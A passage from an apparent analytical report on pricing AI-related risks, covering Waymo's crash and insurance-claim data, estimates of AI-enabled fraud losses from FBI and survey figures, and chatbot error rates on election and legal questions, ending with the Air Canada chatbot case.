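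The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. Only 19% of the crashes with an empty Waymo involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% when it was occupied. If all 64 crashes had involved injuries at the 45% rate, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 66% instead of 75%. An insurer does benefit from empty cars, because they have no passengers to compensate, but this benefit would shrink if Waymo found enough customers to keep its cars full. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen by as much as injuries.

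### What is still unsettled about deaths

In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit six vehicles lined up at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the others. NBC Bay Area reported that federal records showed no earlier fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. No one blamed the Waymo, but the crash still counts in the comparison between Waymos and human drivers, which includes crashes for both regardless of fault.

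Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. But its category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so the total of three implies at most three fatal crashes, unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report on another.

Whether that is fewer than human drivers would have had depends on the exact number and on the benchmark. RAND used deaths per mile on all American roads, including freeways. The IIHS study provides a closer match. On surface streets in the areas it covered, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The table gives the miles a fleet must drive to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower than each benchmark.

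| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed, RAND's national benchmark | Miles needed, surface streets in the IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

At 271.3 million miles, Waymo would pass the local test with one fatal crash and narrowly fail it with two. It would fail the national test in either case. The local result is not settled, since a single crash can reverse it. The local benchmark is also approximate, because it covers 2021 to 2024 and leaves out Atlanta.

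The record will also keep gaining cases that are hard to interpret. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. This crash would belong in a count of crashes involving autonomous vehicles, but presumably not in a count of deaths caused by their software.

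Waymo has some evidence about the risk of fatal crashes that doesn't depend on waiting for deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the simulations can't reveal crashes that the software would cause and a human wouldn't, because the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had.

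### From crashes to insurance claims

Many crashes never lead to a claim against the robotaxi company, since another driver may be at fault. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examined Waymo's reports of its more serious crashes from mid-February to mid-August 2025. According to Futurism's *Wreck Less*, the Waymo was stationary in 24 of the 45 crashes, and another vehicle rear-ended it in 7 more.

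Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have compared liability claims for Waymo's vehicles with those for human drivers. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily-injury claims. Their larger study, which Di Lillo and colleagues published in 2024, covered 25.3 million miles and found 9 property-damage claims and 2 bodily-injury claims. These were reductions of 88% and 92%, so human drivers would have produced about 75 property-damage claims and 25 bodily-injury claims over the same distance.

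These counts are small, so the uncertainty is considerable. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 17 for the 9 property damage claims and from 0.2 to 7.2 for the 2 injury claims. Taking the human rates as known, the true reductions could be as low as 77% for property damage and 71% for injuries, which are still large. Newer cars don't explain the improvement, because compared with human drivers in recent models, the reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

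This study covers 25.3 million miles, about 9% of the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo's safety page includes crash data up to that month but lists no later claims study. If the claim rate had stayed the same, the full distance would have produced about 118 claims. Waymo and its insurers presumably know the actual number. Publishing it would be the most valuable single addition to the public record, although some claims for recent miles would still be missing.

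### Pricing a city with no record

An insurer covering a robotaxi company that expands to Miami needs a rate before the first crash there. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (June 2026), Doyeon Jang tries to provide one using data from cities that already have a crash record. Jang uses 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 and an estimated 116 million miles, derived from the company's published totals.

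Jang first applied the Bühlmann–Straub method, with an overall rate of 5.59 crashes per million miles:

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

These weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, the distance at which a city's own record gets half the weight. That is surprisingly high for cities with dozens or hundreds of crashes. If Poisson variation in the counts were the only noise, K would be below one million miles and every weight would be about 0.9 or higher. The weights are low because Jang measured the noise from how much each city's rate varied between quarters and software versions, which was far more than chance would predict. The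 instability of the rate is therefore a bigger problem than the number of crashes.

Some of that instability may be an artefact of the data. Public data include crashes by software version but not mileage by version, so a version with very few crashes may be safe or may have driven very little. In addition, about 99% of the 648 crashes have the same version label.

The full model estimates the logarithm of the crash rate as a sum:

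log(rate) = baseline + road and weather features + city effect + version effect + city-version effect.

For a new city there is no city effect to estimate, so the model infers one from similar cities. Jang trained a small neural network on road layouts, census data and fatal-crash records for 5,239 map cells in seven cities. On the resulting scale, where 1 means identical, Boston's similarity to San Francisco is 0.87 and Denver's to Austin is 0.76. The model then gives these forecasts, in crashes per million miles:

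| New city | Median forecast | 95% interval | Median after a million miles with no crashes | Median after a million miles with 3 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 | 0.30 | 2.13 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 0.65 | 1.76 |

The upper bound of Miami's interval is about 250 times the lower bound. No insurer could set a price from a range that wide, but it shows how quickly a little local data would improve the estimate.

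The medians look too low. Each is less than half the rate in Phoenix, the safest of the four existing cities. This is probably because the forecasts leave out the effect of the dominant software version, which multiplies the rate by about six in the fitted model. A fleet entering Boston would presumably run that version or its successor. Including the effect would raise the medians to between 4 and 7, close to the rates in the existing cities. An insurer that used the published medians could set premiums at a sixth of what they should be.

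The lack of data on snow is harder to fix. None of the four cities gets much of it, so the record contains almost no information about crash risk during a winter in Boston or Denver. Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Letting the crash rate vary by city worked far better than assuming one common rate, but the learned similarities between cities did no better than treating all cities as equally alike. In simulations where the similarities were correct by design, it took about twelve cities for the similarity measure to outperform a simpler one in 80% of trials.

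The model counts crashes that companies report to NHTSA. These occur 5.6 times per million miles, about 13 times as often as the liability claims in the Swiss Re study (0.43 per million miles). The crash data are richer than the claims data partly because they include crashes that insurers don't pay for. An insurer can't reliably estimate claims by dividing the number of crashes by 13, because the ratio may differ between cities and the two figures come from different years. If it used claims data instead, it could expect about 50 claims over the 116 million miles, with perhaps 3 in Austin.

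### Operators that publish no mileage

Almost everything known about driverless crash rates is about Waymo, because no other company volunteers its driverless mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers found 50 crashes worth reporting to the police for Cruise, 10 for Amazon's Zoox and 10 for all other companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for any of these companies.

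Cruise had 32 such crashes in San Francisco with no human driver in the car, but the mileage needed to turn that count into a rate is missing. Cruise's rate would match the local human rate if those cars drove 13 million miles there, and would be twice as high if they drove half as far. A larger share of Cruise's crashes were serious enough to report, 35% against Waymo's 18%, but this could mean either that its crashes were worse or that it had fewer minor ones.

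*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates, which requires no mileage data. It draws on 2,450 incidents from every company that reports automated-driving crashes to NHTSA. It compares the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, concentrating on driverless ones, with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Two differences held under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of automated-driving crashes than of human ones (0.23 to 0.46 times), as did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times).

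The share of crashes of each type can't substitute for a crash rate, because a company with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same shares. For an insurer, the shares are more useful for estimating severity, since a rear-end bump and a collision at an intersection cost different amounts.

Jang also compared how often cars strike and are struck in rear-end crashes. Among human drivers, each crash has one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to being struck is 1. For driverless cars, it was 0.12. The method uses how often a car is struck as a proxy for how much it drives, so a car that brakes abruptly and is hit more often as a result would look safer than it is. The IIHS study provides some evidence against this problem for Waymo, because other drivers rear-ended its cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven ones, although the interval just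 includes no difference. Without Waymo, Jang's ratio is 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45, so the pattern may extend to other companies.

Three traps in the federal data could mislead anyone who counts them without care:

- Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise enters a remote operator. A search for "None" in the 2021–2024 data returns 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's.
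- Companies tow their own cars after minor damage. In 791 crashes only the automated car left on a tow truck, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. If any tow counts as a sign of severity, backing crashes look ten times as common as they should.
- Driverless cars are often empty, which explains about 42% of the gap in the share of crashes that cause injury.

Jang used a language model to classify the crash accounts, and its errors are a warning for insurers that plan to do the same. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model classified only 7 of them that way, even though Jang had instructed it to ignore fault. The companies write these accounts, and the model's classifications tended to follow their version of events.

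### Driver assistance and prices per mile

For driver-assistance systems, the crash count is incomplete and the mileage is usually missing. An analyst would need the miles driven with the system switched on, by type of road. IIHS points out that these systems also create risks, because people lose concentration while supervising them and many trust them too much. A crash rate therefore measures the system and its driver together, and could change if either changed.

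Insurers can get the missing mileage from cars that transmit it. In January 2026 the US insurer Lemonade announced a policy for Tesla owners that charges about half as much per mile when Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which still requires a human supervisor, is driving. The policy was to begin in Arizona. The car's data separate automated miles from manual ones, so as miles and claims accumulate, the insurer can estimate a claim frequency for each.

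A lower claim rate on automated miles would not, by itself, show that the discount was right. Suppose a driver splits their miles equally between freeways, where they have 1 crash per million miles, and the city, where they have 4, for an average of 2.5. The driver then lets the car handle the freeways, where it is as safe as the driver was. The crash rate on automated miles is 60% below the driver's old average, though nothing has become safer. If the insurer cuts its price for automated miles by 60% and leaves the price of manual miles unchanged, its premiums cover 1.75 crashes per million miles, but it pays for 2.5. To avoid this shortfall, the insurer would have to compare automated and manual miles on the same kinds of road, as Waymo does with its map cells, or raise the price of the remaining manual miles.

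## Fraud committed with AI

Many fraud losses are recorded with dollar amounts, but the evidence about which of them involved AI is weak. Someone who loses their savings to a fake investment adviser usually can't tell whether AI wrote the adviser's messages, whereas a robotaxi's log records whether software was driving when the car crashed. An insurer that covers all payment fraud can set a price without evidence of AI involvement, but estimating how much AI adds to the risk requires it.

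### The FBI's first figures

The largest public count comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime for the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count AI-related complaints separately:

| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | $20,700 |
| AI-related | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
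| AI-related, investment scams | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,100 |
| AI-related, everything else | 18,008 | $261 million | $14,500 |

The AI-related complaints make up 2.2% of the total and 4.3% of the losses. Under the Poisson model, random variation in a count of 22,364 would be less than 1%, so almost all the uncertainty comes from what "AI-related" means.

Few victims lost close to the average of $40,000. In business email compromise, where a fraudster typically poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a company's payment, the 135 AI-related complaints averaged $224,000 in losses, while extortion complaints averaged $1,700. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but bore 39% of the losses, an average of $112,000 each. Complainants under 18 lost an average of $356. These breakdowns are also incomplete, because each complaint is supposed to have one crime type, but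 the AI-related complaints that the FBI lists by type add up to only 13,496.

The average includes people who lost nothing, such as someone who reported a threat but didn't pay. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), only 30% of complaints to the center in 2024 included a reported loss. If the same share applied to the AI-related complaints of 2025, the average loss among complaints that included one would be about $134,000.

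The average loss in AI-related complaints is nearly twice the overall average, and about two-thirds of the gap arises because more of them are investment scams, which are expensive with or without AI. Investment scams make up 19% of AI-related complaints and only 7% of all complaints. If the AI-related investment scams had the average loss of all investment scams, and the other AI-related complaints had the average loss of all other complaints, the AI-related average would still be about $33,600, so the gap doesn't mean that AI doubles the cost of a fraud.

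A single large case can also change the totals. Thiel's *Deepfakes Put Insurers in Deep Water* describes an employee who wired $25.6 million to fraudsters in early 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other senior leaders. One more loss of that size would have nearly doubled the $30 million that the FBI recorded for AI-related business email compromise in 2025.

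### What the AI label misses

A complaint counts as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts at the center review complaints "as appropriate" and add such labels, but the FBI describes no test of whether the fraudster used AI. The label therefore depends largely on what victims noticed. It can miss frauds in which the victim never suspected that a voice was cloned, and it can include frauds in which the victim wrongly suspected a deepfake. It can also include fake funds that promised profits from AI trading, even if people ran the whole scheme without AI.

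Let a be the share of scams that used AI, s the share of those in which the complaint mentions it, and f the share of the other scams in which the complaint mentions AI anyway. Then

share labelled = a × s + (1 − a) × f.

Among investment scams, the share labelled is 4,356 / 72,984, or 6%. Nobody has measured s or f, and different guesses give very different answers:

| Complaints that mention AI when it was used (s) | Complaints that mention AI when it wasn't (f) | Implied share of investment scams using AI (a) |
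|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 3% | 6% |
| 50% | 0% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 42% |
| 10% | 0% | 60% |

More complaints would make the 6% more precise without narrowing this range.

The FBI points out that investment scams cost over $8 billion in total, and argues that the gap between this and the $632 million shows how many victims don't realize the extent of AI's involvement. The gap alone can't show that, since it would also exist if most scammers worked without AI. Better evidence comes from SecureWorld (2026), which reports that the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 while the scams were still running, and that 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed. Those victims are unlikely to have noticed any use of AI.

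Even professionals may be unable to tell when AI was used. In a test described in Milliman's *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, experienced staff shown photos of damaged cars identified the AI-altered ones no more often than chance. AI-written text may be even harder to detect, because a well-written email needn't contain any sign that AI wrote it. This could be one reason only 0.5% of complaints about business email compromise mention AI.

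SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor. That is probably right, because losses where victims didn't notice the AI seem likely to exceed losses where they wrongly suspected it, but this can't be confirmed from the data. There is also no trend to measure yet, since the FBI didn't use the label in earlier years. If next year's count is higher, the reason may be that victims have become more suspicious.

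The FBI's count is still far larger than the number of cases in the news. The news site Cybernews analyzed the AI Incident Database's 346 entries for 2025 and found 132 cases of fraud worldwide, 107 of them involving deepfakes (TechRound, 2026). The FBI received about 170 AI-related complaints for each of the 132 cases. This ratio doesn't measure the share of frauds that reach the news, because one entry can describe a campaign with many victims, and the FBI's label also covers harassment and threats. But it does show that an insurer reading the database would see little of the recorded loss. One entry describes a woman in Florida who lost $15,000 after hearing an imitation of her daughter's voice. Such "distress" scams cost their victims just over $5 million in the FBI's data, less than 1% of AI-related losses.

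### Scaling up to $6.3 billion

Many victims never complain to the FBI. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for this by multiplying the $893 million by 7.1, which gives $6.3 billion. The multiplier is about 1 / 0.14, because 14% of the fraud victims in a 2017 government survey of 51,200 adults had reported the crime to the police.

That 14% is a share of incidents, but the Consumer Federation of America applies it to dollars. It acknowledges that people may report large losses more often, but argues that there is no reliable national figure for the difference. Gallup's later survey of 5,173 American adults, *United States of Scams* (2026), provides some evidence. It found that victims of scams in 2025 reported 3% of those that cost under $125, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)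 or federal law enforcement. The average loss was $5,578 and the median only $500, so large scams accounted for most of the money lost. If victims report 20% of the dollars, the multiplier falls to 5 and the estimate to $4.5 billion.

Other evidence suggests a higher estimate. The 14% covers reports to police of any kind, and many local reports never reach the FBI. Only 7% of the scams in Gallup's survey were reported to federal law enforcement, which would raise the multiplier to 14 and the estimate to $12.8 billion. In another survey, reported by ASIS International, the figure was 15%. The Consumer Federation says its method produces a floor, but $6.3 billion is within the range these reporting rates imply.

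The multiplier also corrects for only one of the two gaps in the record. Roughly, and leaving false labels aside,

recorded AI losses = true AI losses × share reported × share labelled.

Multiplying by 7.1 corrects for underreporting but assumes that victims always noticed the use of AI. If complaints mentioned AI for only half of the losses that involved it, the same method would give $12.6 billion. The survey behind the multiplier also dates from 2017, before cheap voice-cloning apps existed. Victims of a convincing deepfake may be more or less willing to report the fraud than victims of older scams.

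The $6.3 billion is already part of the estimated $148 billion lost to online scams and crimes, because the FBI attaches the AI label to complaints that it has already counted under another heading. The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), could lead readers to count the $6.3 billion twice, because it describes AI-enabled fraud as having "added another $6.3 billion".

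Estimates for all fraud differ almost as widely. Gallup puts losses to individuals in 2025 at $68 billion, with a 95% interval from $33 billion to $114 billion. Americans for Financial Reform quotes an FTC estimate of $195.9 billion in *As Trump Administration Dismantles CFPB, Consumers Face Rising Scams*. The definitions differ (the Consumer Federation's total includes businesses, for instance), but an estimate of AI's share of the losses can't be more certain than the estimate of total losses.

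### Dividing by adults, payments or firms

There are several ways to measure exposure to fraud, and the simplest is to count adults. The FBI's 22,364 complaints, divided by 267 million American adults, come to about 8 per 100,000 adults. The recorded losses come to $3.34 per adult.

Gallup's survey gives a much higher rate because it doesn't rely on people filing a complaint. It found that 5.8% of adults, about 15 million people, were scammed in 2025, and that victims linked 12% of scams to AI or a deepfake. This implies about 700 AI-linked scams per 100,000 adults, or 1.8 million in total, which is 80 times the FBI's count. The 12% comes from fewer than 60 scams and still depends on victims noticing the use of AI, but neither weakness could explain so large a difference.

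Two estimates of losses to AI-linked scams have similar totals but differ widely in the number of incidents and the average loss. The Consumer Federation's total is $6.3 billion, and 12% of Gallup's $68 billion is about $8 billion, if AI-linked scams cost as much as others. But scaling up the FBI's complaints by 7.1 gives about 159,000 incidents at $40,000 each, while Gallup's figures give 1.8 million at $4,400. An insurer selling cover to households would design a very different policy depending on which estimate it believed.

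For a bank, accounts and payments are better measures of exposure because it can count both exactly. But fraud can fall per payment while rising per account. Suppose a bank has a million accounts, and its customers make 100 million payments and report 2,000 as fraud. The next year, the same customers make 150 million payments and report 2,400. Fraud per million payments has fallen from 20 to 16, but fraud per thousand accounts has risen from 2 to 2.4. The average payment has become safer, but customers make so many more payments that the average customer reports more fraud.

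None of these exposures measures how much fraudsters use AI. The natural unit would be an attempt, but attempts are nearly impossible to count. Gallup found that 41% of adults face at least one attempted scam a day, which implies at least 40 billion attempts a year and a success rate of no more than about 1 in 2,600. Nobody knows how many involved AI, and the popularity of free deepfake software, which Abraham and colleagues used as a stand-in, doesn't show this either. If AI makes attempts cheaper, fraudsters could make ten times as many, and there would be five times as many victims even if the success rate per attempt halved.

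An insurer covering companies doesn't need to know how often criminals attempted fraud, because its exposure is the number of firms it insures.

### Pricing fraud without knowing the cause

Coalition, a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, publishes the figures needed for such a rate. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) gives its claim frequencies and average losses for 2025. Multiplying them gives the pure premium:

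| Type of claim | Claims per policy | Average loss | Pure premium | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds transfer fraud | 0.42% | $141,000 | $592 | −29% |
| Business email compromise | 0.47% | $27,000 | $127 | −17% |

Coalition counts thefts of money separately from other break-ins to company email, while the FBI's "business email compromise" category includes the thefts. The FBI's average of $123,000 is therefore closer to the first row than the second.

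If 100,000 policyholders represent about 100,000 policy-years, the first row is based on about 420 claims. The frequency has a relative error of 5% and, by the square-root rule, a credibility of 0.62. With a coefficient of variation of 3, the pure premium would have a relative error of about 15%, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about $410 to $770. Several years of claims would narrow this wide range, and an insurer with its own files could adjust for deductibles, policy limits and stolen money it recovered.

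The 420 claims include every fraud that used AI, whether or not anyone noticed the AI. An insurer that covers the theft regardless of method pays the same $141,000 whether the thief cloned a voice or imitated it, so it can charge $592 plus expenses without knowing how many of the claims involved AI. It therefore avoids the problem of attribution, the main weakness of the FBI's figures. For this product, payment fraud comes close to meeting the first four of the five conditions. The insurer defines the event in the policy, its customers have a financial reason to report losses, it knows how many policies it sold, and claims are frequent.

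If a policy mentions AI, someone has to establish whether the fraud used it. Thiel reports that Coalition sells cover specifically for deepfake incidents and that Chubb has added it to its cover for social engineering, meaning fraud that works by deceiving people. An exclusion for AI would also require someone to show that a voice on the phone was synthetic, but in order to deny the claim rather than support it. Thiel also finds no settled rule about which policy should pay for deepfake losses, and lists five kinds that might. The reinsurer Gen Re, in *Deepfakes in Insurance Fraud*, warns that such losses may fall "silently" under policies that don't exclude them. If the claims end up in several departments' files, no single file will show how frequent they are.

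Claims for all fraud set an upper limit on the cost of deepfake payment fraud. Of Coalition's funds transfer frauds, 71% involved social engineering, with an average loss of $127,000. The pure premium for social engineering fraud is therefore 0.0042 × 0.71 × $127,000, or about $379. If deepfakes work by deceiving people into sending money, deepfake payment fraud can't have cost Coalition more than about $379 per policy in 2025, and it probably cost much less.

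Detecting AI use in each claim wouldn't be enough to measure how much fraud AI causes. A fraudster who used a chatbot to write an email might have succeeded without it. An analyst needs to know how many extra frauds AI caused, and total claims don't show that. Funds transfer fraud became 18% less frequent among Coalition's customers in 2025, while AI tools were spreading. AI may have added little fraud, or better defenses may have prevented more than AI added. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing similar firms that faced different amounts of AI-assisted fraud, and nobody can currently identify those firms.

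### When the volume jumps

An insurer also can't tell from past claims that fraud is about to become more common. Suppose a tenth of the 420 claims involve AI, and a new tool makes that kind of fraud four times as frequent. Claims rise by 30%, to 546, and the pure premium rises from $592 to $770. If half the claims already involve AI, the same tool raises the total to 1,050 and the pure premium to $1,480. An insurer that doesn't know what share of claims now involve AI couldn't choose between these forecasts, even if it knew the tool was coming.

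An insurer of Coalition's size would notice the jump fairly quickly, though. Coalition's 420 claims average 35 a month. After two months of the smaller increase, 30%, such an insurer could expect about 21 extra claims, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of a two-month total. Late reporting would delay the signal less than for most AI harms, because victims have a strong reason to report quickly. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) advises that recovering stolen money often depends on the first 48 hours. An insurer with 1,000 policies expects only about four such claims a year and couldn't distinguish a 30% rise from chance.

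An insurer that notices the jump can't change the price of policies it has already sold. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes insurance premiums as lagging the actual cost of claims. If the insurer sells one-year policies evenly through the year, the average policy has six months left when fraud increases. Even if the insurer changed its prices immediately, it would lose about $89 on each existing policy in the smaller case and $444 in the larger one. It can cover the smaller loss by adding a margin for error to its premiums, but the larger loss would use up most of a year's pure premium. That loss would affect every customer at once, because they all face the same fraudsters using the new tool.

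The cost of past claims can also change after the year ends. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Coalition's average cost for business email compromise in 2024 was $35,000. Coalition has since announced a 28% fall to $27,000, which implies an earlier average of about $37,500. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a revision of this size would be normal as older claims are settled.

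Fraudsters can also use AI against insurers, by submitting altered photos of damage that never happened. Thiel cites a 300% increase in doctored claims photos between 2022 and 2023, reported by Allianz. An insurer that misses a fake claim pays it and records it as genuine. The cost still enters next year's premium, but the insurer may conclude that cars are crashing more often. The law firm Debevoise, in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), warns that a growing number of undetected fakes could make it harder for insurers to estimate how much to set aside for claims. This problem affects even lines of insurance that are unrelated to AI and have decades of good data.

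## Chatbot errors and harm to chatbot users

A fraud victim usually finds out that money is missing, but someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may ignore it, act on it without coming to harm, or lose money and never connect the loss with the chatbot. Many researchers have measured how often chatbots are wrong by asking them questions. The total loss also depends on how often users act on wrong answers and how much they lose when they do, and there are almost no public data on either.

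### From a wrong answer to a paid loss

If the exposure unit is a question, a chatbot's pure premium is a product of three factors:

expected loss per question = wrong answers per question × harmful outcomes per wrong answer × paid loss per harmful outcome.

The third factor is an average in dollars, and harmed people who receive nothing count as zero.

Suppose a retailer's chatbot answers a million customer questions a year. The retailer checks a random sample of 2,000 answers and finds 100 wrong, so the error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 6%. Nobody has followed up the customers, so the other two factors are guesses. The retailer thinks that one wrong answer in 200 costs a customer money, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20. It expects to pay an average of $20 per harmed customer, but this could be anywhere from $2 to $200. Its best estimate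 of the yearly loss is

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.005 × $20 = $5,000.

The error rate is uncertain by a factor of about 1.2 in either direction, and the other two quantities by a factor of 10 each. When independent quantities are multiplied, the squares of the logarithms of their uncertainties add. Here the sum is 0.006 + 1 + 1, its square root is 1.416, and 10^1.416 is about 26, so the yearly loss could be about 26 times higher or lower than $5,000. The table shows how better data would change this uncertainty.

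| What the retailer improves | Uncertainty in the loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Factor of 26 | $190 to $130,000 |
| Checks 200,000 answers instead of 2,000 | Factor of 26 | $190 to $130,000 |
| Learns harmful outcomes per wrong answer to within a factor of 2 | Factor of 11 | $450 to $56,000 |
| Learns both of the last two factors to within a factor of 2 | Factor of 2.7 | $1,800 to $14,000 |

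Checking a hundred times as many answers does not visibly reduce the uncertainty, because the error rate contributes only 0.3% of it. Nearly all published research on chatbot mistakes is about the error rate.

### How often chatbots are wrong

The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several tests on the same subject, so they can be compared. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had asked seven chatbots real voters' questions. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's article, 6% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

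The 14% is an average across products with very different error rates. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because the researchers did part of the work through the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers with the web version and found them similar. An insurer would also have to consider whether test results apply to the setup a customer uses, since a business that builds on Claude adds its own instructions and documents, which affect the error rate.

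The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies disinformation, ran a test with a more detailed scoring guide. In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*) asked six chatbots 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. Before scoring, they compiled a full answer to each question from official sources. A language model then flagged possible faults in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts made the final judgments.

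In English, 6% of answers were inaccurate, another 6% were outdated and 16% were incomplete. The summary counts only the inaccurate and outdated answers, 12% in total, as potentially misleading. But the scoring guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead a voter who followed it to a failure such as a rejected ballot. Including incomplete answers raises the potentially misleading share to 29% (the rounded figures add up to 28%). With 900 English answers, chance could move the 29% by only about 3 percentage points, far less than the 17-point difference between the two definitions.

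Other tests differ even more. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports Forum AI's test of four chatbots. The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI. CyberScoop reports that both systems' error rates had fallen to zero when the researchers retested them in three states in 2026.

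| Test in 2026 | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, two chatbots, retest | Error | 0% |
| ISD, six chatbots, English | Inaccurate | 6% |
| ISD, English | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, seven chatbots | Inaccurate or outdated | 14% |
| ISD, English | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI, four chatbots, election questions | At least one factual error | 36% |
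| ISD, Spanish | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 45% |
| States United, ChatGPT | Incomplete list of candidates for governor | 89% |

*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports another review, which covered 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots and found error rates as high as 48%. The researchers asked different questions, tested different chatbot versions and defined errors differently, so these results don't contradict each other, and none of them is a general error rate for chatbots on elections.

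The measured error rate depends as much on the mix of questions as on the definition. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of common questions wrong and 30% of unusual ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 16%. If 95% of users' questions are common ones, the error rate they experience is 3.4%. ISD chose its states partly because their rules had recently changed, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that the results reflect these riskier conditions instead of typical performance. They also asked each question only once, although a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

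For legal research, the published error rates are higher but older. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that research tools sold to lawyers hallucinated, or made things up, at rates of 17% to 33%. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) puts the rate for general-purpose models at 58% or more. It also reports that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. Those generations include GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the finding may not apply to current models.

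Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use scores from such tests as "quasi-actuarial data" when they set prices. The scores could work for comparisons, though they can't produce a price in dollars on their own. If two chatbots do the same job and their mistakes are equally harmful, the one with twice the error rate should cost twice as much to insure, because the last two factors cancel out. ISD's results show why mistakes may not be equally harmful. A fifth of DeepSeek's answers in English relied on past elections, and a date from 2024 can make someone miss the vote, while an answer that leaves out one of several valid forms of identification may do no damage.

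### What Air Canada's chatbot cost

The Air Canada case is one of the few in which the public can trace a single chatbot error through a user's reliance on it to the resulting harm. On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already flown. It also linked to a page that said customers could not claim the reduction after flying. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused to refund part of the fare.

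In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. If an insurance policy with a C$1,000 deductible had applied, the insurer would have paid nothing toward the award.

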